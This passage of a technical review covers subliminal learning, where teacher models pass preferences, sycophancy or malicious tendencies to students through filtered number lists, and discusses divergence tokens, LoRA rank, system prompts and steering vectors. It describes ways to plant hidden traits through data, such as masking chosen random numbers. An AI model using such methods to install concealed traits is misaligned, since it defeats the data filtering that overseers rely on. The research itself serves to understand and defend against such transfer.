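| Reply so far | Lion teacher's next digit | Snail teacher's next digit |
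|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 (62%) | 1 (60%) |
| 61 | 2 (58%) | 2 (59%) |
| 612, | 7 (51%), then 5 (47%) | 5 (51%), then 7 (47%) |

If both teachers always write their most probable digit, they both write 612 first, so a student can't learn from those digits which animal its teacher loves. The divergence token is the first digit of the second number, where the lion teacher writes 7 and the snail teacher writes 5. The two prompts changed the probabilities by only four percentage points, but the choice was nearly tied, so that was enough to change the digit.

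A preference can survive even when the teacher never writes an improbable token, because the signal is in which of two likely digits it chooses. Neither 7 nor 5 needs a general association with lions, since the lion prompt might change the choice from 5 to 7 in one list and from 7 to 5 in another.

Divergence tokens also help explain the shuffling result. Suppose the teacher generated 735 after 612, when 7 and another digit were almost equally likely. If shuffling moves 735 to a list where 7 was the obvious next digit, or where 735 makes no sense, it no longer shows which digit the teacher produced after 612. Shuffling keeps the number in the dataset but removes most of the information, which came from where the number appeared.

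*The Balloon Effect* found such choices in sampled lists too. It gave teachers with different animal prompts the same random draws, so that two teachers would diverge only where the trait changed a choice. On average, prompts about large animals shifted these choices towards higher numbers, and prompts about small, slow animals shifted them towards lower ones. Such a shift affects a wide range of numbers slightly instead of singling out one, such as 087. But any model could associate big animals with big numbers, so this association can't be the main reason transfer works mostly between models with the same starting weights.

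The main evidence that transfer depends mostly on divergence tokens, a small fraction of all tokens, comes from masking. A masked token stays in the list the student reads but is left out of the training loss, so the student isn't trained to predict it. Later papers differ slightly on the result of the Schrodi group's masking test. Nief and colleagues report that masking the divergence tokens eliminates the effect, while *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) reports that masking them weakens transfer and that training on them alone preserves it.

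*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* measured how concentrated the signal is in a few tokens. For 7,288 texts from a teacher with a preference for owls, it calculated how much each token's probability differed between owl prompts and neutral ones. On average, the five tokens with the largest differences made up 67% of the total difference in a text. For 7,404 texts from a teacher with a tendency towards malicious responses, they made up 71%. The comparison used different prompts from the one that had generated the texts, so the concentration isn't due to the wording of a single prompt.

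Some of this is true almost by definition, because if teachers always write their most probable token and two of them never diverge, their datasets are identical and no student could learn different traits from them. The experiments also show that divergences are rare and that the rest of the list contributes little. They don't explain why a prompt about lions makes the teacher more likely to write 7 at a given point, or why a student that learns to write 7 there should acquire a preference for lions. Blank and colleagues make this criticism of both accounts, which they say locate the signal but don't explain how it gets from teacher to student.

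### Unnecessary is not the same as uninvolved

The Schrodi group's results show that entangled tokens aren't necessary for transfer. They don't show that entangled tokens contribute nothing when they are present.

Suppose a model names owls 10% of the time, and training on a teacher's full lists raises this to 45%. If entangled numbers accounted for 30% of that rise in log-odds, a student trained without them would still name owls 31% of the time. An experimenter would correctly report that transfer persisted, but noise could hide the drop from 45% to 31%. Nief and colleagues found that results vary a lot between datasets from the same teacher.

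It also matters where the experimenter sets the cutoff for entangled tokens, because numbers just below it may still have weak links to the animal. Removing the top-ranked numbers is a good test of whether a few numbers like 087 carry the preference, but a weaker test of whether hundreds of numbers each carry a little of it.

An entangled number can also be a divergence token if its link to the animal decides a close choice of next token. The finding that transfer works without entangled tokens implies that something else can decide such a choice too.

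### When overlap does carry a preference

Madl built a case in which overlap between output vectors clearly carries the preference. In the experiment described earlier, a student that never trained on the teacher's favoured token still picked up the preference, but not when Madl edited the token's output vector to remove its overlap with its nearest neighbours.

That edit also shortens the vector, which could by itself make the token less competitive. Madl therefore ran several experiments that did not change the vector. One removed both the favoured token and the neighbours from the training objective.

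| Neighbours left out of training | Final probability of the favoured token |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| 5 | 33% |
| 20 | 21% |
| 100 | 3% |

Leaving out equally common tokens chosen at random made no difference, although these figures come from a single run. The opposite test used no trained teacher. Madl took the original model's probabilities, raised those of the token's neighbours, and trained a student to match the result. With 20% of the probability on the neighbours, the favoured token rose from about 0.007% to 7%, and with 40% it rose to 13%. Putting the same extra probability on random tokens left it at 0.02% or less.

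Madl also checked whether the amount of overlap predicts the strength of the effect. Because the favoured token plays no part in the training objective, Madl could train a student once and then swap in 27 different output vectors for that token. Vectors with no overlap with the neighbours produced no transfer. Across all 27, the rank correlation between overlap and the rise in the token's logit was 0.73. In a model 17 times as large, it was 0.62.

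The arithmetic nearly guarantees these correlations. If training moves the hidden state in a direction that raises the neighbours' logits, it must also raise the logit of any token whose output vector points the same way. The experiment confirms that training moves the hidden state like this, but it doesn't establish that overlap explains why some preferences transfer better than others.

Madl found that a token's overlap with its neighbours poorly predicts how much transfer occurs. An early comparison of a few tokens, chosen to differ widely in overlap, seemed to show more transfer for tokens with more overlap. But when Madl sampled 50 tokens per model without regard to overlap, the rank correlation between overlap and transfer was −0.17 in a Qwen model and +0.16 in a Pythia model. Overlap appears to be necessary for this kind of transfer but not to determine its amount.

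Madl's experiment on number lists is closer to ordinary subliminal learning. The probability of the teacher's favourite digit rose to 1.7%, which is small, but even students trained directly on the digit reached only 7% to 23%. Removing the overlap eliminated the effect, whether the teacher sampled its lists or always wrote the most probable token. But 36 of the digit's 40 nearest neighbours were other number tokens, so number lists were unusually well suited to transmitting this trait. The nearest neighbours of "owl" are mostly other birds and other spellings of "owl", which a list of numbers doesn't contain.

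Other traits don't seem to be transmitted this way at all. Madl trained a teacher to agree with users' false claims, then trained a student on the teacher's probabilities with words such as "yes" and "wrong" removed. The student acquired 63% of the teacher's tendency. Also removing the neighbours of those words reduced this only to 59%, whereas the same step had almost eliminated the preference for a single token.

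Madl therefore argues that what carries a trait depends on the trait itself and the training data, and that there is no real conflict with Schrodi's group. Transfer survives the removal of the most entangled tokens in one set-up but collapses in the other. For preferences carried by number lists, Madl allows that divergence tokens "may carry the bulk".

### Answer letters

Both accounts have support in one model, Qwen2.5-7B. *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* reports that an answer-letter bias transferred in seven of the eight models tested, with shifts from less than 0.2 to about 10 percentage points. In Qwen2.5-7B, entanglement geometry predicted which letters transferred most strongly. Masking the divergence tokens in that model cut the shift to a quarter of its size, and the remaining shift was within the noise.

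The results are compatible if the student picks up the bias at divergence tokens and the geometry of the output vectors affects how strongly that bias shows up for each letter. The evidence about geometry is weaker because there are only four letters to compare, and a random guess would put them in the right order one time in 24.

### Random numbers and no teacher

In the more recent *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) replaced the teacher's replies with numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 999 by a random number generator, so no model with a preference helped choose them. They then changed a student's favourite animal just by masking some of the numbers during training.

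To decide which numbers to mask, they first trained a student on all of them. They then estimated how much each number had pushed the student towards the target animal. If *ℓ* is the training loss on one number and *L* is the loss on answering "elephant" when asked for a favourite animal, the estimate is

influence = ∇L · ∇ℓ

The gradient ∇ℓ describes how the loss on that number changes with each of the model's weights. A small training step moves the weights by −η∇ℓ, where η is the step size, which changes *L* by about −η(∇L · ∇ℓ). A positive influence means learning to predict the number also makes "elephant" a more likely answer. Long and Paulo scaled the gradient for elephants to a standard length and subtracted the average for 16 other animals, so that a number wouldn't score highly just for making every animal more likely.

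Finally, they trained new students from the original model on the same 19,990 lists, but masked the 27% of numbers with the most negative influence. These are the results for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, averaged over five training runs.

| Target animal | Named before training | Named after masked training |
|---|---|---|
| Elephant | 17% | 80% |
| Cat | 2% | 54% |
| Lion | 13% | 47% |
| Wolf | 4% | 45% |

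Masking the numbers with the most positive influence brought each animal's rate down to about zero. Masking random numbers left the rates close to where they started. The method was much weaker for animals that the model rarely names, such as snakes, dragons and orangutans, whose rates reached only 6% to 8%. It barely changed the rate for polar bears.

This matches the earlier toy model of token entanglement, in which equal numbers of 087s and 412s cancelled out. Masking the 412s leaves only the push towards owls. Long and Paulo's results are good evidence that learning to predict particular numbers can change a model's favourite animal, the last of the three steps in Zur's explanation. The results also show that such a change does not require a teacher's sequences or divergence between teachers, since random lists have neither.

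However, the influence was spread widely. Masking 1% of the numbers raised the elephant rate to only 22%, compared with 18% to 21% for random masking. Masking 10% raised it to 50%, and the rate peaked at 92% when half of the numbers were masked. To test whether a few especially influential numbers were responsible, much like divergence tokens, Long and Paulo ranked all the numbers by influence and masked one tenth of the ranking at a time. The elephant rate rose steadily from 1% when they masked the most favourable tenth to 50% when they masked the least favourable. Nearly every part of the ranking had some effect, which fits many weak links better than a few strong ones.

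It's unclear whether real teachers transmit traits through these links. Long and Paulo used the student's gradients to pick the numbers that would have the greatest effect, but a teacher with a preference for elephants doesn't choose numbers that way. The method also worked best in models that have single tokens for multi-digit numbers. Qwen2.5, the usual model for experiments on subliminal learning, lacks such tokens. Llama 3.1 has them, but Nief and colleagues found no subliminal learning in it.

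The most effective numbers differed between models, even between base models trained with the same recipe but a different random seed or data order. This fits the finding that subliminal learning works mainly between models with the same starting weights. It also suggests that the links are largely accidents of a model's original training, since separately trained models tend to share similarities that come from meaning.

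When Long and Paulo calculated the influences from the original model instead of a trained student, masking the unfavourable numbers raised the elephant rate to only 25–28%. Masking the favourable ones still worked, lowering the rate to 12% when they masked a tenth of the numbers and to 3% when they masked 27%. So some of the link between numbers and elephants exists before fine-tuning, but much of it seems to develop during fine-tuning. Long and Paulo call their work preliminary and say they are unsure why the method works.

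## How much do fine-tuning failures depend on the training set-up?

A preference for an animal can fail to transfer because the model has no usable link between that animal and the numbers, or because the student's training was poorly suited to learning the link. Most published successes and failures come from much the same set-up: about 10,000 number lists, rank-8 LoRA and the model's default system prompt. If a different set-up turns failures into successes, then the published failures reflect the set-up at least as much as the choice of animal.

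### LoRA rank

Nief and colleagues varied the LoRA rank from 1 to 512 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and kept the rest of the training set-up the same. The table shows, for some of these ranks, the percentage of answers that named the teacher's animal.

| LoRA rank | Cat | Eagle | Owl | Wolf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.5 | 4.7 | 1.3 | 8.9 |
| 2 | 10.7 | 16.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 39.0 | 22.8 | 10.9 | 20.8 |
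| 32 | 12.3 | 21.1 | 16.1 | 50.4 |
| 64 | 10.6 | 35.3 | 21.4 | 46.3 |
| 128 | 1.4 | 71.9 | 13.5 | 37.1 |
| 512 | 1.8 | 6.5 | 0.9 | 10.3 |

Transfer broadly rises with rank and then falls. It peaks at rank 8 for cats. The group's text gives a peak at rank 64 for eagles, owls and wolves, but its tables show peaks at 128 for eagles and 32 for wolves. There was no transfer for dolphins at any rank, and the effect disappeared under full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the model's weights.

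If 20% counts as a success, transfer fails only for owls among these four animals at rank 8. At rank 64 it fails only for cats, the standard example of an animal that transfers. It fails for all four at ranks 2 and 512.

Nief and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA. A student can match the teacher's numbers by memorising which digits tend to follow which, or by acquiring the preference that shaped them. In their view, the student acquires the preference only when trained with LoRA at certain ranks. They don't know why the best rank differs between animals, but they guess that it depends on how confident teacher and student are at the divergence tokens. If both put most of their probability on a single digit, a simple change to the weights may be enough. If both spread it over several digits, matching the teacher may take a more complex change.

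### Learning rate

At least the left side of the inverted U, where the rank is low, may be an artifact of the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Nief and colleagues used the same learning rate, 0.0002, at every rank, although the best value depends on the rank. They also set α equal to the rank, so the addition to the weight matrix is *BA*, a sum with one term per unit of rank. If each step moves the entries of *A* and *B* by similar amounts at any rank, a sum of one term changes the model much less than a sum of 256. A learning rate that suits the middle ranks is then too small for the lowest.

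In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) tuned the learning rate separately for each rank and for full fine-tuning, choosing the rate that produced the strongest preference without making the student's writing incoherent. With 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, the left side of the U disappeared. Transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily up to rank 256, and the same decline appeared for all four animals tested. The rank-1 student named cats in 87% of its answers, compared with 15.4% for rank-1 students in the earlier experiments, which used fewer lists and an untuned learning rate.

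Keeping only the best of several learning rates inflates the results, much as searching for the best number inflates the results of subliminal prompting. But it does this at every rank, so it is unlikely to have caused the trend across ranks.

Transfer still failed on the right side of the U, under full fine-tuning. With the same 25,800 lists, a fully fine-tuned student named cats only 3% of the time, even at its best learning rate. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer under full fine-tuning in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct or OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI.

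Feng's group then showed that transfer can also occur without low rank. With 10,000 lists, rank-256 students barely acquired the preference. When a penalty pulled their LoRA matrices towards zero, they acquired it about as strongly as rank-8 students trained without the penalty, or more strongly. Training on more lists also strengthened the preference at high ranks. Even full fine-tuning could produce transfer, but it needed orders of magnitude more lists than rank-2 LoRA.

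The label "LoRA artefact" is therefore too strong. A tightly constrained student can acquire the preference from the usual amount of data, while a less constrained one needs more data or some other constraint. Feng and colleagues hypothesise that constraints favour simple solutions, and that a love of cats explains the lists more simply than thousands of separate facts about digits. They expect the best amount of constraint to depend on how complex the teacher's trait is.

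Two groups that used the same model, rank and number of lists got quite different results. Blank and colleagues' cat students averaged 67.7% over six runs, up from a starting rate of 2.0%, while Nief and colleagues' averaged 39.0%, up from 9.5%. Blank's group used an α of 32 instead of 8, half the learning rate, and two passes through the data instead of three. Any of these could have contributed to the gap, as could differences in the test.

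### The system prompt

The system prompt used during the student's training is easy to overlook because it doesn't mention animals. Qwen2.5's default is "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. You are a helpful assistant." Nief and colleagues trained students on lists from a teacher that favored wolves, using this prompt, a version that named ChatGPT and OpenAI instead, or an empty prompt, and tested each student with all three. These are the percentages of answers naming wolves at rank 32.

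| Prompt in training | Tested with Qwen prompt | Tested with ChatGPT prompt | Tested with empty prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4 | 19.9 | 12.9 |
| ChatGPT | 0.7 | 95.7 | 13.0 |
| Empty | 2.3 | 18.8 | 16.0 |

The effect is large when the Qwen or ChatGPT prompt is the same in training and testing, and mostly vanishes when it differs. The 19.9% for a student trained with the Qwen prompt and tested with the ChatGPT prompt probably isn't partial transfer, because students trained with an empty prompt gave nearly the same figure in that test. The model may name wolves about 19% of the time whenever it is told that it is ChatGPT. This is hard to check because the group reports only one starting rate per animal, 8.9% for wolves.

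Changing the prompt can also reverse which animals succeed. The next table compares students at rank 8, each tested with the same prompt it was trained with.

| Prompt | Cat | Eagle | Owl | Wolf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 39.0 | 22.8 | 10.9 | 20.8 |
| "Claude" and "Anthropic" in place of "Qwen" and "Alibaba Cloud" | 0.7 | 9.2 | 15.7 | 65.6 |
| "ChatGPT" and "OpenAI" in their place | 0.6 | 5.6 | 0.6 | 97.9 |
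| Three sentences of gibberish | 1.3 | 39.6 | 16.8 | 10.2 |
| Empty | 2.4 | 10.9 | 1.7 | 19.9 |

Cats rank first with the default prompt and last, or tied for last, with the ChatGPT prompt. Some of the variation presumably comes from the prompt's effect on an untrained model, but that effect can't account for the 97.9% figure. A fixed property of wolves and cats can't account for it either, because the teacher's preference, the kind of data and the starting weights are the same in every row.

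To locate the effect, Nief and colleagues switched the LoRA addition on and off at individual tokens while the student was answering. Most of the preference remained when the addition was active only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt, and almost none remained when it was active everywhere except that word. The important part of the addition was in the early feedforward layers, which process each token position separately. When the system prompt was empty, the effect moved to the markers the chat format puts around every message. Training without the chat format removed the effect.

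This helps explain how training on numbers can affect a question about animals. The training examples and the question have little in common apart from the system prompt and the format markers. If the student predicts the teacher's numbers better by changing what it computes at the word "Qwen", that change remains when someone asks about its favourite animal. The earlier toy model of token entanglement assumed this carry-over. In real students it depends on the shared text, so when transfer seems to fail, the student may have learned the preference only in response to text that the test prompt lacks.

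The test prompt doesn't have to match the training prompt exactly, though. Owl students trained with the default system prompt named owls 10.9% of the time at rank 8. When the experimenters moved that prompt's text into the user's message for the test, the rate was 46.0%.

### Getting transfer from Llama

Hu and colleagues used the shared text to produce transfer where the standard method had failed. Their two Llama students had changed very little after ten passes through the data, even at the best of five learning rates. The group reasoned that the student has to reproduce the effect of a system prompt it never sees, so training should work better if it were more like learning a new prompt.

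Two changes to the training set-up each produced transfer in the Llama models. The first added 16 tokens, either random vocabulary items or emojis, to the student's system prompt and kept them there for the test. These tokens mean nothing, but they give the student more shared positions at which to store a change. The second froze the whole model except its embedding matrix, which holds the tokens' input vectors. Training only the unembedding matrix, which has the same number of weights, produced less transfer than training only the embedding matrix.

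The success of embedding-only training fits the results about shared tokens. This training changes only the vectors of individual tokens, and the questions about animals contain no numbers, so new vectors for the digits can't affect the answer. The effect must come from the system prompt, the format markers or ordinary words that occur in both the training data and the questions. Embedding-only training also resembles subliminal prompting, because in both cases the layers stay fixed and only their input changes, but the changed input may not act in the same way.

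The weak result for the unembedding matrix doesn't count against token entanglement, because in Zur and colleagues' account, as in the toy model, training changes the student's hidden state but not the output vectors.

These experiments weaken one argument against a shared mechanism. Velmurugan's two-way link appeared in Llama 3.1 but not in relatives of Qwen2.5, which is the reverse of the pattern for subliminal learning. However, Llama can learn subliminally from number lists with a different set-up. Blank and colleagues also passed on a preference for tigers to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using a teacher's paraphrases of ordinary text instead of numbers. The mismatch between model families may reflect how well the standard recipe suits each family.

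### Why plain gradient descent can fail

Whether a student acquires the preference can also depend on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves each weight *w* in proportion to its gradient *g* on the current batch of examples:

w ← w − ηg

where η is the learning rate. Adam, the usual choice for language models, keeps a running average *m* of each weight's gradient and a running average *v* of its square:

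w ← w − ηm/√v

Dividing by √v puts the weights' updates on a similar scale, so a weight with a small but steady gradient moves about as far as one with a large steady gradient. A gradient that keeps changing sign mostly cancels out in *m*.

In the invented example below, one weight has a large, erratic gradient, and another has a small, steady gradient that leads towards the teacher's preference.

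| | Erratic weight | Steady weight |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Alternates between +10 and −10 | Always 0.01 |
| Movement per step, SGD with η = 0.001 | 0.01, back and forth | 0.00001 |
| Movement per step, SGD with η = 0.1 | 1, back and forth | 0.001 |
| Movement per step, Adam with η = 0.001 | Almost none | 0.001 |

Nief and colleagues' training runs last about 450 steps. Over that time, Adam would move the steady weight by 0.45, while SGD at the same learning rate would move it by only 0.0045. SGD can match Adam if its learning rate is 100 times larger, but then the erratic weight jumps by 1 at every step, which may wreck the model.

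Blank and colleagues found much the same problem in real students. The gradients from a cat-loving teacher's number lists had a small but consistent component towards the teacher's internal shift, but a small fraction of the LoRA weights had far larger gradients and dominated the updates. Students picked up the preference when trained with Adam but not with SGD, even after the group adjusted the learning rates so that both ended with a similar training loss.

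In a further test, Blank and colleagues froze the tenth of the weights whose updates Adam scales down most and gave all the others the same scale. This is close to SGD without the outliers, and the preference transferred. Adam's advantage therefore seems to come from limiting updates to a few outlier weights. They say they have no principled explanation for why transferring the preference requires this.

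Other groups disagree that SGD fails. Nief and colleagues report that it worked about as well as AdamW, a variant of Adam, and reached a similar training loss. Blank and colleagues could not reproduce this result with the same settings. Feng and colleagues report that SGD produces transfer when there is enough data. This suggests that its failures, like those of full fine-tuning, depend on the rest of the training set-up.

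### Why more data helps

The number of lists matters in most of these disputes. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) found that larger datasets strengthen the teacher's trait in the student and often narrow it from a broad tendency to the intended preference. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained students on number lists and measured how far the students' internal representations of unrelated images shifted towards the teacher's trait. The average shift was 0.81% of the distance to real images of the trait after training on 10,000 lists, and 5.44% after training on 100,000.

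Small datasets might contain too little information about the preference, or they might contain enough but have it obscured by noise, because each written number is only one random draw from the teacher's probabilities. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, separated these explanations in a simplified version of the experiment. They gave the teacher its preference by adding a known vector to its residual stream. The student could learn only one vector, so the cosine between the two measured how much of the teacher's vector it had recovered.

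Students trained on the teacher's full next-token probabilities recovered the vector almost exactly from a few hundred lists, while those trained only on the sampled numbers recovered it much less accurately even with tens of thousands. A small dataset therefore contained the information, but sampling noise kept students from using it.

The group's mathematics explains why the noise does so much damage. Some directions in the residual stream strongly affect which numbers the model predicts, and others hardly affect them. Let λ measure this effect for one direction, and let δ be the length of the teacher's vector along it. After *k* steps of plain gradient descent, the student has learned approximately

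[1 − (1 − ηλ)ᵏ] δ

plus an error from the sampled numbers. With long training, the variance of that error approaches 1/(Nλ), where *N* is the number of tokens in the training data. With η = 0.5 and *N* = 10,000, two directions would compare as follows.

| λ | Learned after 10 steps | Learned after 500 steps | Typical error after long training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.9% or more | 0.01 |
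| 0.01 | 4.9% | 91.8% | 0.1 |

The student needs hundreds of steps to learn the part of the preference that barely affects the numbers, but the eventual error in that part is ten times as large. Training for longer therefore captures more of the signal but also adds noise. More data reduces the noise, so the student can train for longer before further training does harm.

Chen and colleagues' measurements follow this pattern. With 500 lists, the student was closest to the teacher's vector after 100 steps. By step 1,000, its error, averaged over groups of directions, was 2.8 times what it had been before training. With 8,000 lists, the student was closest after 880 steps. New replies to the same 500 requests helped as much as replies to new requests, as expected if the problem is noise in the replies.

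A LoRA can change a student in far more complicated ways than a single vector can, and Chen and colleagues leave open whether their account extends to LoRA students. If it does, it could explain why constraints help, because a low rank or a penalty would limit how much noise the student can fit. The account would also fit Feng and colleagues' finding that repeating a small dataset doesn't have the same effect as adding new lists, since each pass repeats the same errors in the sampled numbers.

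It could also explain some odd results about training time. The peacock preference appeared only after more than two passes through the data, yet when Blank and colleagues extended their main Qwen experiments from two passes to ten, the results became less clear. If some preferences depend more than others on directions with a small λ, no single number of passes will suit every animal.

### When the test misses the preference

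Some apparent failures come from how the experimenter counts answers. Feng and colleagues noticed that many students reply "Qwen" when asked to name their favourite animal in one word, but still mention the teacher's animal when answering everyday requests, such as one for a short story. Scoring only exact matches on the one-word question would miss this. The same behaviour might also partly explain why the share of cat answers fell from 9.5% before training to 1.4% at rank 128 in Nief and colleagues' results, since the share should have stayed roughly the same if the preference had simply failed to transfer.

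Fine-tuning can also strengthen a model's preference for an animal without that animal appearing in its sampled answers. Amjith and colleagues trained students on lists from a teacher that hated owls. None of the students' sampled answers named the owl as a favourite, although the students gave it a higher log-probability than the original model did. Studies of subliminal prompting usually measure the probability itself, which would have shown this increase, so the same small effect can count as a success for subliminal prompting and a failure for subliminal learning.

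### How much a failure counts

Suppose that the standard recipe fails half the time for animals whose preference can transfer, and always fails for animals whose preference can't. One failure then only doubles the odds that an animal's preference can't transfer. The 50% is invented, but results change with rank and system prompt, which suggests that it is plausible. A success is much stronger evidence that the preference can transfer, provided that a control student doesn't show the same increase.

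This weakens the comparison that led Zur and colleagues to propose a common cause, because all 11 of their fine-tuning failures came from one set of published experiments. Of the three animals they name as shared failures, dogs later transferred through selected number lists, and well-chosen numbers in a prompt worked for lions. Only bulls have no known counterexample, possibly because hardly anyone has tested them.

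Successes are less affected by the training set-up, but their overlap with prompting is also hard to interpret. Fine-tuning can work for cats but not owls at LoRA rank 8, and for owls but not cats at rank 64, while the animals that work with a number in the prompt don't depend on rank. The overlap between the two methods can therefore change even if the link between numbers and animals stays the same.

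Whether fine-tuning fails probably depends partly on the concept. The four animals that Blank and colleagues couldn't bring out by steering, including raccoons and frogs, also failed to transfer. Steering involves no student training, so a poor choice of rank or optimiser can't explain why steering failed. Dolphins are weaker evidence because, although they failed to transfer at every LoRA rank that Nief and colleagues tried, the learning rate was always the same.

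## Could something other than token entanglement cause both effects?

Steering predicts fairly well which animals transfer, so the way a model represents an animal internally may matter more than any number linked to the animal's name. Several alternatives to token entanglement start from that representation, or from the system prompt that elicits it. Researchers developed nearly all of them to explain fine-tuning, but a theory of both effects must also account for what a sentence such as "You love the number 23" does inside the model.

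### Steering vectors

Blank and colleagues propose that the teacher's system prompt acts like a steering vector, and that the student learns roughly the same vector. They measure both as average changes in the residual stream:

v_teacher = E[h(trait prompt, x) − h(neutral prompt, x)]

v_student = E[h_student(neutral prompt, x) − h(neutral prompt, x)]

Here *x* is a request for numbers, *h* is the original model's residual stream at the marker that opens its reply, and *h*_student is the same for the student. v_teacher is the change in the residual stream caused by an animal prompt with the weights fixed, and v_student is the change caused by training with the prompt fixed.

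If the account is right, the student's shift and v_teacher should point in similar directions. The cosine between them rose steadily over the first 1,000 training steps for every trait, but stayed at about 0.1 for control students, whose teacher had a neutral prompt. The group then intervened on each vector in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4b.

| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Remove v_teacher from the prompted teacher while it writes its lists | Students acquire almost none of the preference |
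| Add v_teacher to a model with no animal prompt and train students on its lists | Students acquire the preference |
| Reset the student's activity along v_student to the original model's level | More than half of the trait-related behaviour disappears |
| Add v_student to the untrained model | The model expresses the trait more often |

The same pattern held for computer code, for paraphrased text and for a teacher that had its preference from fine-tuning.

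These are strong results, but the experimenters chose the layer and strength separately for each test. To replace the system prompt in Qwen, for instance, they added v_teacher at three times its measured length. Some extra strength may be fair, since a prompt acts at every layer and the vector was added at only one. Still, the test shows only that an amplified version of the average shift is sufficient. Blank and colleagues don't claim that the vector explains everything. In Qwen, adding v_student restores only part of the preference for cats, and removing it doesn't eliminate the preference entirely.

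The account does explain how numbers can transmit a preference they don't refer to. A vector that makes a model talk about cats also has arbitrary side effects on which digits it writes. Filtering removes the mentions of cats but leaves the side effects. A student that learns the vector to reproduce those side effects also acquires the preference for cats. Blank's group found that students learned even random vectors from steered teachers, though those vectors produced no recognisable trait.

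It also explains broad traits better than token entanglement does. A student trained on number lists from a teacher with a pirate prompt began "Ahoy, me hearties!" when asked to introduce itself at a party. For token entanglement to explain this, the numbers would need to be linked to a whole vocabulary of pirate words, and to make those words more likely only where a pirate would use them.

Blank and colleagues make a similar point about animals. They say that a model that prefers cats never answers "cat" when asked for its *least* favourite animal. If training only made the token "cat" more probable, that answer should become more probable too. But in Amjith and colleagues' experiment, a teacher that hated owls made "owl" more probable as a *favourite* animal, which looks more like a boost to the token or the topic than a copied attitude.

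An easy test of subliminal prompting would be to tell Qwen that it loves 23, then ask which animal it likes least. The answer "cat" should become less likely if the prompt makes Qwen favour cats, but more likely if it directly raises the probability of the "cat" token.

The steering account predicts that "You love the number 23" shifts the residual stream in the same direction as a cat prompt. The raw cosine between the two shifts would be misleading, because both prompts contain "You love" and "You think about", and that shared wording alone would make the shifts similar. A better test would first subtract the average shift for many numbers from the 23 shift, and the average shift for many animals from the cat shift. If the two remainders still point the same way, removing the cat direction during the prompt about 23 should bring "cat" down from 90% towards its original 1%. Blank's group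 didn't test this, because they used only teachers whose prompts named the trait, and Velmurugan's patching of whole hidden states can't answer the question either.

### Do students of prompted teachers learn a vector?

The best evidence that number lists can encode a vector comes from teachers with no animal prompt. *Subliminal Steering* (Morgulis and Hewitt, 2026) trained a vector to make a frozen model give a target answer such as "cat", then added it at nearly every layer while the model wrote numbers. In all four models tested, students of these teachers acquired animal preferences more reliably than students of prompted teachers. Steering only some of the teacher's layers made the student's own shift peak around the same layers. Subtracting the vector instead of adding it generally reversed the student's shift.

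They then tried to recover the vector from the lists alone. They froze the original model, gave it one new vector, and trained only that vector to predict the teacher's numbers. The table gives the cosine between the recovered and original vectors for nine animals. The averages are calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 0.75 | 0.59 (owl) | 0.86 (dog) |
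| Phi-3-mini | 0.68 | 0.64 (owl) | 0.73 (lion) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.67 | 0.49 (tiger) | 0.84 (penguin) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.52 | 0.45 (tiger) | 0.60 (panda) |

Two random vectors of this size would have a cosine of around 0.02, so the numbers contain a precise record of the steering. For dogs, which Zur's group listed as a failure for both methods, the cosine still reached 0.78 in Qwen.

But the method failed on lists from prompted teachers. Morgulis and Hewitt mention this only as a preliminary result, and they say recovery assumes a teacher with one fixed vector added across a band of layers.

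*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, by Hadley and Gultepe, compared steered and prompted teachers in Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, using 30,000 lists per animal. Students of both kinds of teacher picked up the preferences. (Llama students of prompted teachers named the target animal almost every time, although other groups found little or no transfer in this model with the standard recipe.) However, the students differed internally. After training on lists from a teacher steered towards cats, the student's average shift closely matched the cat vector at the layer where the teacher was steered. For the student of a cat-prompted teacher, the match did not peak at any layer, although this student liked cats at least as much.

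Hadley and Gultepe also trained a single vector on each kind of list. The vector produced a stronger preference than a full LoRA did when trained on lists from steered teachers, but no reliable preference when trained on lists from prompted teachers. They conclude that the lists encode both the teacher's preference and how the teacher got it.

Hadley and Gultepe's result seems to contradict Blank and colleagues', but the two groups compared students with different vectors. Hadley and Gultepe took the model's state after "Tell me about cats" and subtracted the average for 55 animals, which leaves a vector for cats as a topic. Blank's group compared "You love cats" with a neutral prompt, so their vector also includes whatever all prompts about loving an animal have in common. Their control students had a neutral teacher, so the high cosines could come largely from that common part. v_student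 must also contain something specific to the animal, because adding it makes the model name the right one. Still, students of prompted teachers could match Blank's vector fairly well and Hadley and Gultepe's hardly at all.

The failure to train a vector on prompted lists is harder to explain. If one vector captures most of a prompt's effect on the numbers, training should recover it. Steered teachers may leave a stronger signal than prompted ones. Hadley and Gultepe steered at a strength of 8, and Morgulis and Hewitt used the highest strength at which the model could still do the task. A fairer comparison would reduce the steering strength until the steered and prompted lists differed equally from ordinary lists. Until someone does that, we can't tell whether the different results come from the kind of teacher or the strength of its bias.

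The steering account is probably right that a direction in the residual stream explains much of subliminal learning, at least in Qwen. It is much less certain that this direction is nearly all a prompted student learns. The same doubt would apply to a number prompt, which also changes attention and the activity in every layer, and may not reduce to one vector.

### Context distillation

Hu and colleagues start from what the training asks of the student. A prompted teacher is the original model plus some extra context, and the student has to match it without that context. Training a model to behave as though a missing prompt were present is called context distillation. The loss for a model with weights θ and system prompt *s* splits into two parts:

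L(θ, s) = E[H(teacher)] + E[KL(teacher ‖ model)]

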